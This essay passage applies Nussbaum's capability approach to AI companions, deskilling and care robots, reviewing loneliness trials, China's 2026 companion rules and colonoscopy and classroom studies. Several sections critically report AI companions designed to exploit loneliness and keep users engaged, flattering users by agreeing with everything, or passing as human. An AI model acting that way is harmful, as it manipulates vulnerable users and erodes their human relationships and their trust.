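The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, proposed a right to meaningful human contact in *Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017). The report was written for the parliamentary assembly (PACE) of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. Van Est and Gerritsen thought existing human rights were a practical starting point for regulating robots and AI, and proposed only one other new right, the right not to be measured, analysed or coached.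 PACE then recommended a narrower version of the right to human contact, under which older and disabled people who receive care could choose contact with a human over a robot.

A care-home resident whose children visit every week may have close relationships and still feel like an object on a production line because a robot washes, dresses and feeds her. Her complaint falls under the second part of affiliation, being treated as a dignified being. The right specifies what dignity requires in care and makes clear that the home owes it to her. It also protects her when nobody is making a decision about her, which a right to human review would not do. The assembly's emphasis on choice suits a theory of capabilities, because another resident may prefer a machine to a stranger for help in the bath.

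The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee is more concerned with people who have nobody. In *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), she argues that everyone needs a secure tie to at least one other person and general acceptance in the wider social world, and concludes that there is a human right against social deprivation. Her paper *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* defines such deprivation as a persistent lack of minimally supportive contact and social inclusion, such as prisoners suffer in long solitary confinement, rather than as poverty. She thinks people also need to be able to *give* support, and that they cannot realise their other rights without social contact.

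Brownlee's proposal sets a threshold of one secure tie, whereas Nussbaum's item has no threshold. This is a low minimum, but a social worker could find out whether somebody meets it. Although the right cannot oblige any particular person to become a friend, it can oblige a prison to end solitary confinement or a council to send a visitor.

### A companion no one can tell from a person

In an invented case, Tom has talked with Nora every evening for six years and believes she lives in another city. She remembers his stories, teases him, and comforted him when his brother died. Nora is an AI system, but nobody could tell from her messages or calls.

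The bioethicist Nancy Jecker holds that people can form meaningful connections with sociable robots and gain many of the same benefits for health and happiness as they do from human company. If company is valuable because of how it makes people feel, Tom has everything that matters.

Others think friendship has to be reciprocal. In an essay for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Arnet grants that an AI companion can offer a steady hand or a kind word, but argues that it can't offer mutual caring. When Nora says she has had a bad week, Tom worries and tries to cheer her up, but there is no one who had the bad week. Like the analyst whose manager deletes her reports, he is making an effort that helps no one. Nussbaum describes affiliation as living "with and toward" others, and Tom only appears to be living toward someone.

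This objection assumes that Nora has no experiences, which the example leaves open. If kindness could please her and neglect could hurt her, Tom would have someone to care for. Some philosophers would still see a difference. Katie Couric Media's *AI Companions Can Give Constant Support*, an essay whose author developed the idea with the philosopher John Symons, argues that close relationships depend on being finite and sharing a history. Choosing to love someone means something because people cannot love everyone, whereas a system that can talk to a million users at once gives up nothing to talk to Tom.

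Caring seems to matter more to friendship than having limited time, though. A company could limit each copy of Nora to one user for life, but that alone would not make her a friend. And if someone who needed no sleep and had endless time really cared about Tom, it would be odd to say she was not his friend because she gave up nothing to spend time with him.

Affiliation also includes equal standing, and Nora's respect cannot give Tom that among his neighbours, his colleagues or the officials he deals with. So if nobody is behind Nora's messages, she gives Tom support but not affiliation. The support still fits Nussbaum's list under emotions, which includes attachments to things as well as to people.

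Tom has not opted out of human friendship, because he thinks he already has it. Someone who knows her companion is a machine, and prefers it to friends she could easily see, has made a choice like a hermit's. Users can therefore only make that choice if they are told they are talking to a machine.

### A person with no other company

Edith, also invented, is 84 and cannot leave her house. Her husband and friends have died, and her only regular visitor is a nurse who comes once a month. She talks to an AI companion for an hour a day, knows exactly what it is, and says that hour is the best part of her day.

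Taking Edith's companion away because it is not a real friend would be cruel. Arnet warns that turning to language models may be the next stage of the disease of loneliness instead of a cure, but Edith was isolated before she had one. Another objection is that the companion thwarts her capacity for friendship, and that this is bad in itself even if she never feels worse. This objection applies better to Tom, who is trying to be somebody's friend and failing without knowing it, than to Edith, who wants conversation and gets it.

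Artificial company helps Edith, but she remains below the threshold for affiliation. Her contentment does not show that she has enough human company, because it may be an adaptive preference, meaning that she has adjusted her wants to what is available. The main danger is that the council will see that she is no longer unhappy and decide not to send the volunteer it had planned to send.

Critics also worry about the companies that sell companions. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises two of their criticisms. Jacobs argues that companions reproduce loneliness in a digital form, and Muldoon and Parke use "cruel companionship" to describe companies exploiting loneliness by designing companions to keep people using them. Edith's companion would be cruel in this sense if it discouraged her from telephoning her niece. But a companion can also bring people together. The paper describes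 Liv, an AI agent that joined its owner's group chats. The owner thought the chats became more active because people had something to test and joke about. One owner's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that a companion's effect depends partly on its design.

### What people gain by giving care

Most discussion of care robots is about the people who receive care. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that this overlooks how giving care can benefit the carer morally. By looking after somebody, a person can learn patience, empathy, and that everyone depends on others at some time. A robot that takes over the care may deprive the carer of these benefits. Vallor does not reject such robots, however, because a carer without help may become too exhausted to care well. For example, a machine that lifts a heavy father out of bed may leave his daughter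 with the strength to sit and talk to him.

AI companions raise a similar worry because they need very little care. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports on interviews with young adults about their romantic relationships with AI. Some described these relationships as largely one-sided because they could focus almost entirely on their own needs. The paper suggests that this may make the friction, compromise and mutual care of human relationships seem less worthwhile. It relies on self-reports, so it cannot show how often this happens.

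Vallor argues that caring for others can improve a carer's character, but that would not justify denying help to the women who do much of the world's unpaid care, often without having chosen it. Disabled people do not exist to improve their carers, and they may value the independence a robot gives them. Vallor's argument therefore supports giving people the opportunity to care for others, with enough time and help to do it well, but not a duty to do so. This fits Brownlee's claim that people need to give support as well as receive it.

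### Trials of AI companions

AI companions can make people feel less lonely in the short term. To test what causes this, De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), gave people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4. One was a caring companion, one was a general assistant that offered no emotional responses, and one could help only with unit conversion, arithmetic and grammar. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, companions relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant, watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to be that users felt heard.

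A stranger is a low standard, however, because people don't usually look to strangers for company. The review also describes a study in which people exchanged daily texts with either a chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But a peer can also introduce someone to other people, which may be part of the benefit.

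*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic).

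By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time socialising with other people. These changes are not good evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every participant used one and the time of year could have had the same effect. The differences between conditions are more reliable, but tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, participants who used voice scored an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who used text, and those who had personal conversations scored about 0.03 points higher than those who had open-ended ones.

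People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This result attracts the most concern, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Someone whose friend moves away in the second week may both become lonelier and chat for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the team's preregistered questions, which were about voice and topic, not duration. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people like Edith or Tom.

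*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether companion chatbots change people's social lives by assigning participants either to chat with the companion Replika or, as a control, to play word games. After three weeks, the study found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships, though that may be too short a time for a friendship to lapse.

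Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended, by the second survey, to use them more for companionship and to tell the chatbots more about themselves. Continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, which the researchers link mainly to less time spent with other people in person.

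The link is weak. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations through lost company. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey. Some users may have lost their friends first and then turned to a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and intensive users were less likely to do so.

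Averages may also hide opposite effects. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that results vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use, and cites research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly among people with little human support. Those people also have the most to gain from a companion. A council would learn much more about how to help Edith from a year-long trial that gave some isolated people AI companions and others human visitors than from further studies of students and office workers.

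### When other people prefer machines

People who never use AI companions can still lose human company because of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when users turn their attention from family and friends to an AI, those relatives and friends lose opportunities for support and shared experiences. Television and books also compete for people's time, but they are poorer substitutes than AI companions for a friend who listens.

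Suppose Mina wants company on Saturday and has five acquaintances she could ask. The figures here are invented. If each acquaintance independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one will is 97 per cent (1 − 0.5⁵). If most people come to prefer an evening with an AI, and each acquaintance's chance of accepting falls to 10 per cent, Mina's chance of finding company falls to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The proportional drop is larger for group activities. To play bridge, she needs at least three of the five to accept, and the chance of that falls from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Her acquaintances are free to stay at home, and none of them has excluded her or discriminated against her by doing so.

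People who still want human company can look for one another. If one person in ten does, a city of 500,000 has 50,000 of them, and Mina can join a club there. A village of 300 has only 30, and perhaps none of them is her age or plays bridge. The people who lose human company would mainly be those who live in small places or cannot travel.

Human company could also become scarce without most people preferring machines. Imagine a social club with 100 members:

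- 30 would rather talk to an AI, whoever else comes.
- 30 enjoy the club but stop coming if attendance falls below 75.
- 30 stop coming if it falls below 50.
- 10 always come.

When the first 30 leave, attendance drops to 70, which is too low for the next 30. After they leave, 40 people remain, so the third group leaves as well, and only ten people are left. Ninety members now spend their evenings with AI, although 60 of them would have preferred a busy club. But if the second group had been willing to come as long as at least 65 people came, the club would have kept 70 members.

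A theory that secures capabilities for each person separately can easily describe Mina's loss. She still has her social skills, so her internal capability is intact, but she has lost the combined capability because other people are no longer willing to keep her company. It is harder to say who should do something about it, since her acquaintances have not wronged her. Evaluators would also have to interview people who don't use AI, because they might find no one who had lost anything if they only asked AI users about their own lives.

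Under Brownlee's minimum, Mina has a claim that her society not be arranged so that she has no realistic chance of a secure tie to anyone, even though no particular neighbour has to spend Saturday with her. One might object that nobody is entitled to other people's company, and that a man whom no one wants to marry has not suffered an injustice. But he wants a particular kind of relationship that depends on another person's love, whereas Mina may be losing the chance of any regular company at all.

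A government cannot supply willing friends in the way it can keep a bus running when passengers leave, but it can make it easier for people to find one another by paying for the club's hall, running transport from the village or shortening working hours. Nussbaum's requirement that a society protect the institutions that support affiliation already justifies such measures. In the invented club, subsidised membership might keep attendance above 75, which would help 70 members without stopping anyone from talking to an AI. Restricting the AI would also help those members, but it would make the 30 who prefer it worse off.

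A friend may repeat opinions she formed with her AI companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that people will feel the influence of other people's companions through their social networks. If the companions all have similar personalities, they may make their users more alike, and if they agree with everything their users say, each user may drift toward views that other people find hard to tolerate. In either case, people who avoid AI themselves would still feel its effects.

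### China's rules on companion services

In April 2026, China published its first rules specifically for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. As Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, the rules apply to public services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt.

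Under the rules translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not pander to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships are damaged, or make replacing social interaction a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. These duties also protect users' families and friends, who benefit when the relationships survive. But regulators will find it much easier to check for a reminder than to prove that a service damaged a marriage. Even with a year of data, Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether chatbot use or the lack of company came first.

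The rules are stricter for children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 per cent said they would rather talk to AI alone than to people. Answers to a single question do not show that these children talk to fewer people. Still, the reasons for compulsory schooling also support some limits on children's use of AI companions.

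The first draft of China's rules would have banned services that simulate family members for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final version has no such ban. It encourages providers to develop companionship services for the elderly and requires them to give older users guidance and clear warnings. This seems right for somebody like Edith, who could gain a lot from a simulated grandson as long as she knew he was simulated.

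The rules affected more people than their wording required. They do not ban romantic companions for adults, but Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI services, suspended their custom companion features before the deadline. Fines are modest, usually up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), but regulators can also order a service to stop. CNA describes users saving their chat histories and mourning companions they had talked to for years. One user from Jiangxi province wrote that human love is "a luxury" that is hard to acquire later if you aren't born with it.

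The rules offer that user very little. They even require providers to ask users for details such as a guardian or emergency contact, though an isolated person may have nobody to name. Restricting companions can preserve human company for people who still have friends, but people who have none need a visitor, a place to meet others or a way of getting there. A reasonable threshold would combine Brownlee's minimum with the choice that the Council of Europe's assembly recommended. Everyone should have a realistic chance of regular contact with at least one person who knows them, and anyone who depends on care should be able to have a human provide some of it. Under this standard, Edith could keep her companion, but the council would still have to provide her with a visitor.

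## Capabilities that are lost when they are not used

Edith can talk to her companion every day and still accept a visitor when one comes. A citizen who skips five elections can likewise vote in the sixth. With capabilities like these, a government can secure the opportunity and let people decide whether to use it. This rule is harder to apply to abilities that fade without use. Someone who leaves all her arithmetic or reasoning to a machine may, after some years, lose the ability to do it herself.

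The argument from disuse turns this worry into an objection to the rule:

1. People keep some abilities only if they exercise them.
2. AI makes it easy, and often sensible, to leave them unexercised.
3. So people may lose a capability through their own free choices.
4. So to secure the capability, a government may have to secure some exercise of it.

If the argument works, some functionings that people are now free to decline would become compulsory.

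### Whether experienced people lose their skill

People can lose abilities they stop using, such as a language they learned at school. In *How does AI affect how we learn?*, the psychologist Stone (2025) compares careless use of AI to taking a robot to the gym to lift the weights for you. He also mentions research suggesting that habitual use of satellite navigation may impair people's spatial abilities.

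The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced a system for marking possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 patients examined before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examined without AI afterwards.

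The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may explain the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

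*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is more convincing for the number of advanced adenomas per patient, which hardly changed, than for the number of all adenomas per patient, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that only just missed statistical significance.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget so much. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention may be much easier to correct than a lost skill. The evidence is also mixed, since an editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

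### Skills that people never acquire

There is more evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers.

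Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. The ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4, gave correct answers only about half the time, but its errors of logic on a practice problem had no clear effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. The exam came straight after practice, so it did not measure how much any group remembered later.

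Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in three randomised experiments with American adults. In the largest, participants worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, and the control group 77 per cent. In a reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

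These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The control group had just practised without help, while many in the AI group had not. Some of the AI group also seem to have stopped trying, as the group skipped 8 per cent of the final reading questions, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. The experiments show what people miss out on when AI replaces practice, but not whether adults lose abilities they already have.

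The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes a longer-term study by Strömberg and colleagues of more than 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24 per cent, took about two years to appear. However, pupils chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school.

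Other trials found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was still there a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used an AI assistant did no worse once they lost it, and that those with less education did slightly better than if they had never used it. But the follow-up came immediately after the main task and did not require the same skills.

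Much seems to depend on how people use AI. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, those with AI averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Engineers who left the whole job to AI scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain things or asked about concepts scored between 65 and 86 per cent. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help. The Chinese pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as other pupils when they spent as long on their homework.

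Keen learners may be more likely to ask for explanations, so these comparisons could partly reflect who the users were. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that the chatbot's design matters, because the pupils did not choose which version they got.

### Whether people choose to lose a skill

The second step is plausible because each decision to use AI can make sense by itself. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the cumulative effect of delegations that may each be reasonable and efficient. In the larger fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the AI group said they used it mainly to get answers. They had little reason not to, since they were not paid for correct answers and did not know they would lose the AI.

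People often don't choose the loss itself, though the third step assumes that they do. In the Polish centres, whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination, so the doctors did not choose. The Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. Liu and colleagues also suggest that getting instant answers changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working without AI feel harder the next time. If so, people who choose to use AI are less free when they next decide whether to use it.

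Employers can also take away the chance to practise. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) compares the abilities, skills and knowledge that occupations demanded in 2011 and 2025, using an American database of job requirements. Within an occupation, the requirements most exposed to AI tended to rise. But across 372 occupations, total requirements fell in those more exposed to AI overall. With exposure measured by AI's performance on standard tests, total requirements fell about 3.5 points more in an occupation that was 0.25 higher on a scale of exposure from 0 to 1. The difference was about 6.5 points when exposure was measured by the number of publications about AI.

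Cantarella and colleagues conclude that jobs are becoming narrower, which would leave workers fewer skills to practise. However, a lower total could mean that jobs demand a little less of everything. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, and the measure based on publications ranks physical stamina as the ability most exposed to AI. The study describes what jobs require, but workers may have abilities that their jobs don't use.

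If an employer or a school made the decision, the obvious remedies are to give workers and pupils more say in it or time to practise. Neither requires the government to make anyone practise.

### When losing an ability means losing a capability

The third step also treats losing an ability as losing a capability. But a tool can sometimes make up for a lost ability, which leaves the combined capability intact. A man who has forgotten long division can still work out his share of a restaurant bill if he has a phone. A tool can also provide a combined capability that a person never had. *Brainrot* (2026), which is mostly critical of AI's effects on skill, describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without.

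Losing *mental arithmetic* is fairly harmless because calculators are cheap and almost always right, and people usually want only the result. They still need enough sense of number to notice when they have typed an extra zero. Liu accepts that calculators may also weaken people's performance without help, but says in Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that AI lets people hand over reasoning in many domains.

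*Navigation* is less clear. A commuter who depends on her phone loses little, because she can ask someone the way if it fails. A hill walker whose phone dies in fog may not get home unless she can read a map. If she can't, she was capable of finding her way only while the phone worked. The case for keeping a skill therefore depends on how often the tool fails and what happens when it does.

*Judging an argument* is different because a tool cannot fully take it over. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should leave her job, and it gives her a long argument for staying. To use this advice well, she has to judge whether the argument is good, or at least whether the assistant deserves her trust. A second assistant could check the first, but she would still have to decide which to believe. If she can only accept the advice, she may end up in the right job, but she has not exercised practical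 reason and could not do so if she wanted to.

There is little evidence that AI has weakened this ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people judged claims more accurately with AI's help, but became less accurate over time on new claims they judged straight after using it. According to the paper, none of the recent experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill, and surveys in which people report thinking less critically describe their experience rather than their abilities.

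The colonoscopy study shows why it is worth directly measuring how well doctors and AI perform together. Patients need the doctor to find the adenoma, with or without help. With the AI system on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that AI made the doctors better than they had been on their own. In randomised trials, however, AI raised the detection rate by an average of about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these trials may exaggerate the benefit, because doctors who are used to AI may do worse than normal when they work without it in the comparison group.

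### Required practice in childhood

Nussbaum already accepts the fourth step for children. She allows compulsory schooling because children need it to develop the capabilities they will have as adults, and schooling could not do this without requiring children to exercise those capabilities. A child who gets all her answers from a chatbot misses the exercise that justifies requiring her to attend.

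Children may need to practise only some of the things a machine can do. The case for practice is strongest for abilities that no tool can replace, such as judging an argument, and for those that children need in order to learn something else. Liu and colleagues put fractions in the second group, because pupils who have not mastered them cannot go on to algebra. A child who never learns to add fractions by hand will be unable to learn many later subjects, even though she may never need the skill itself as an adult.

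In 2026, New York City's schools barred about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade from using AI. According to Nautilus' *Mere Minutes With AI Causes a Sharp Drop in Persistence*, the schools' chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said that children learn best "when they are wrestling with hard problems".

The research supports his reason for the ban better than it supports the details. The Chinese pupils were in grades 7 to 12, so most would have been too old for the ban to apply. Their losses were also concentrated among those who rushed through their homework, and a rule about schools may do little to prevent that. A complete ban excludes tutoring programs as well as programs that give answers. Pupils may lose little from this, since the Turkish tutor did not improve exam results, but later versions may teach better. A school could instead require some unaided work and mark it separately.

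### The paternalism objection

Compulsion is much harder to justify for adults. If a government made every adult spend an hour a month evaluating arguments without AI, it would be treating them like schoolchildren. People often let abilities lapse, as when an emigrant stops speaking her first language or a pianist sells the piano. They may regret it later, but few people think the state should have made them practise.

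A defender of compulsion can reply that these cases differ from ordinary opting out. Gandhi could have ended his fast by eating, but someone who has lost an ability cannot simply decide to use it again. A government that values people's freedom to choose has a reason to stop them from destroying it, just as courts refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery.

This reply is strong where a loss is complete and permanent, but few losses of skill are. People can usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A government can therefore secure an adult's capability by giving her a realistic chance to regain the ability, for example through evening classes and time off work to attend them. The fourth step would then require the government to secure *opportunities* to use the ability, which fits Nussbaum's rule.

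Judgement is again the difficult case, because people who have lost it may not notice and so may never look for a class. This is the best argument for compelling adults to practise. But if the government tested citizens' judgement, it would be marking opinions about itself, which is also the drawback of measuring the accuracy of their beliefs. It would be safer to make sure that children develop good judgement, and to offer adults free and private ways to test their own.

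Professionals are different because other people depend on their skill. A hospital that requires its doctors to practise without AI is protecting patients, so the paternalism objection does not apply. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation authority has advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot, so that they can still fly safely if it fails.

### Keeping skills in use

Regular practice without AI can harm patients. Suppose AI really does raise adenoma detection in colonoscopies by 8 percentage points, and a hospital has its doctors do every tenth colonoscopy without it. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would be examined without AI, and the doctors would miss adenomas in about 8 of them that they would have found with it. To make up for this, the practice would have to raise detection among the other 900 patients by about 0.9 points. That is possible, since an alert doctor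 may notice what the system overlooks, but if doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, no patient should have to be put at this risk.

Tools that teach may avoid some of this loss. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help within a mathematics program that encouraged pupils to get three answers right in a row. The combination produced the most encouraging results on a later test, but the gains were marginally significant and mostly on material the pupils had practised. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests a program that gives users feedback meant to help them regulate their own use of AI. According to its title, the feedback made them rely on AI less.

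Adults who can choose their tools may not choose ones that teach. Liu and colleagues call measures aimed at users "band-aids", because users are still tempted to take the answer. They want developers to design AI for people's long-term competence. But someone who only wants to finish her tax return has good reason to be annoyed by hints. A reasonable compromise is to offer hints first to people who say they want to learn, and let them ask for the answer if they change their minds.

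For some skills, it may be enough if a few people keep them. A lost walker doesn't need to know how to navigate with a map if a mountain rescue team has several members who do and can reach her in time. But the people who keep a skill eventually have to be replaced. The Polish doctors had learned their skills long before the AI system arrived, whereas trainees who always work with one may never become good enough to replace them. Firms that hire fewer beginners would make the shortage worse. A hospital that wants to have doctors in twenty years who can work without AI has to train some without it now, and accept that they will work more slowly than they would with it.

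A small reserve of experts is a poor substitute for most people's ability to judge arguments. Experts can check an AI system's claims about a vaccine on everyone's behalf, but they cannot decide for a woman whether her reasons for leaving her job are good. If only a small group could tell a good political argument from a bad one, everybody else could still vote but would have to trust that group to tell them how.

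## Testing whether an AI system leaves people's capabilities intact

A hospital can test whether its doctors still find adenomas without AI by having them work without it. Testing whether a system leaves people able to do everything on Nussbaum's list is harder. For each person separately, an evaluator has to decide what counts as reaching each threshold, determine whether the person reaches it, and compare this with what the person could do before the system arrived. Roemmich and colleagues apply such thresholds to uses of personal data, and other writers have applied the capability approach to AI systems more generally.

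### A formal model of what a person can do

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the list into conditions that any use of AI should meet. They adapt Sen's notation, illustrated here with the example of an older woman who likes to read.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | A bundle of resources, including information | Her savings, a bus pass, the library's opening hours |
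| X | All the bundles she could get | What she could buy or borrow with what she has |
| c | Her own characteristics | Her eyesight, her ability to read English |
| s | Relevant features of her society | Where the libraries are, who is welcome in them |
| f | A way of using resources | Taking the bus to borrow a novel |
| F | All the ways of using resources open to her | Borrowing, buying, listening to a recording |
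| b | The functionings that result | Reading what she likes, along with everything else she does and is |

What she achieves is then b = f(x; s, c). She can choose x and f, but when she chooses, she cannot change c or s, which contain her conversion factors. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she could reach by choosing x and f.

The function r rates any b on each of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, so r(b) is a row of ten numbers. The threshold θ (theta) is a row of ten minimum levels. Q∗ is the part of Q in which every number in r(b) is at or above its minimum. London and Heidari call Q∗ a person's real freedom and hold that everyone is entitled to a non-empty Q∗. Their first condition is that nobody may use AI, or anything else, in a way that empties it.

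A person must be able to reach all ten minimums *at once*, and the ten numbers are not added together. If a father can afford either food or heating but not both, no b in his Q contains both, so his Q∗ is empty. The families Wolff and de-Shalit describe, who can eat properly only by evading car tax, are in a similar position. But a woman who loves her job and works far too many hours has lost nothing she is entitled to, provided she could work less and still be above every minimum.

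The second condition protects people's own plans. Let v(b) rate each option b by how well it serves each of a person's considered goals, such as a career and a family life. One option beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. M is the set of options in Q that no other option beats. It may contain several very different lives, because people don't have to put career and family on a single scale. After any interaction, for each option in M, the person must still have an option that v rates at least as good for every goal.

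The first condition alone would be too weak, since it would let a government take away every way of life but one, as long as that one was adequate. The second seems too strong. When a program takes over the translation of hospital leaflets, a translator who loved that work may lose her best option and get nothing as good in return. The second condition would then forbid the hospital to use the program, and by the same reasoning it would forbid anyone to open a bakery that ruins an older one. London and Heidari limit people's claims to reasonable plans that respect others' basic entitlements, but the translator's plan is reasonable and respects those entitlements. The second condition works better as a reason to look for a replacement for the lost option than as a veto on the change.

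London and Heidari let the threshold θ depend on c so that they do not hold a profoundly disabled person to a level she could never reach. But AI can change c, for example by letting someone's skills lapse. If that person's threshold fell along with their abilities, a system that had weakened those abilities would pass the test. Evaluators should therefore use the threshold that applied before the system arrived.

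### Coercion, deception and other failures

Discussions of AI often call very different wrongs "bias" or "unfairness". London and Heidari use their model to distinguish these wrongs. One of their examples is a device that monitors an older person at home. A son might want his mother to have one because he cares most about her safety, while she cares more about her privacy.

If he installs it for her own good, although she knows the risks and has decided against it, he commits *unjustified paternalism*. If he threatens to stop doing her shopping unless she agrees, he uses *coercion*, because he threatens to make her Q worse and has no right to. If he hides how much the device records, he uses *deception*. She could still refuse it, but she doesn't know she has a reason to. The aim of *exploitation* is somebody else's material gain. The manufacturer would exploit her if it sold her recordings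 with no regard for her goals. A person can be exploited even when she accepts an offer freely and with full information, if the terms are unfair. London and Heidari count such unfairness as a shortfall in affiliation, because it means treating her as a mere instrument.

Unjustified paternalism and exploitation are both kinds of *domination*. A person dominates another if he has so much power over her information or circumstances that she does what he wants, whatever her own goals are. Coercion and deception are common ways to do this. These distinctions affect the remedy. Telling the mother exactly what the device records would end the deception, but it would not help her if her son was threatening her.

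The two conditions can miss domination when the person with power over someone never uses it. A son who can switch off his mother's heating from his phone, but never does, has removed nothing from her Q. But she is unfree on Pettit's view of freedom, because her son could interfere whenever he liked. An evaluator therefore has to ask who could take an option away, as well as whether anyone has.

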